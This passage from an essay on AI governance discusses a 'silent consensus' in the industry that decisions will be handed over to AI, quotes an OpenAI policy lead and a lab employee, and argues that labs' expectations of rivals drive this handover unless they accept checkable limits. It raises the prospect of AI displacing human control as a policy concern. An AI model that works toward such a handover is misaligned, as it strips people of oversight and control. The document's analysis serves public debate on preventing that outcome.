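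Others dislike the idea of a handover but expect it anyway. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on how a free society should adapt to AI, calls this expectation a "silent consensus" in the industry. He says it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he couldn't see any other (*Handing over humanity*, 2026).

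This expectation can help cause the handover. Ana and her neighbour both change because neither trusts the other to refuse, and a lab that expects its rivals to hand decisions to AI has a similar reason to do so first. Public statements in favour of human control won't remove that reason unless the labs also accept limits that their rivals can check.
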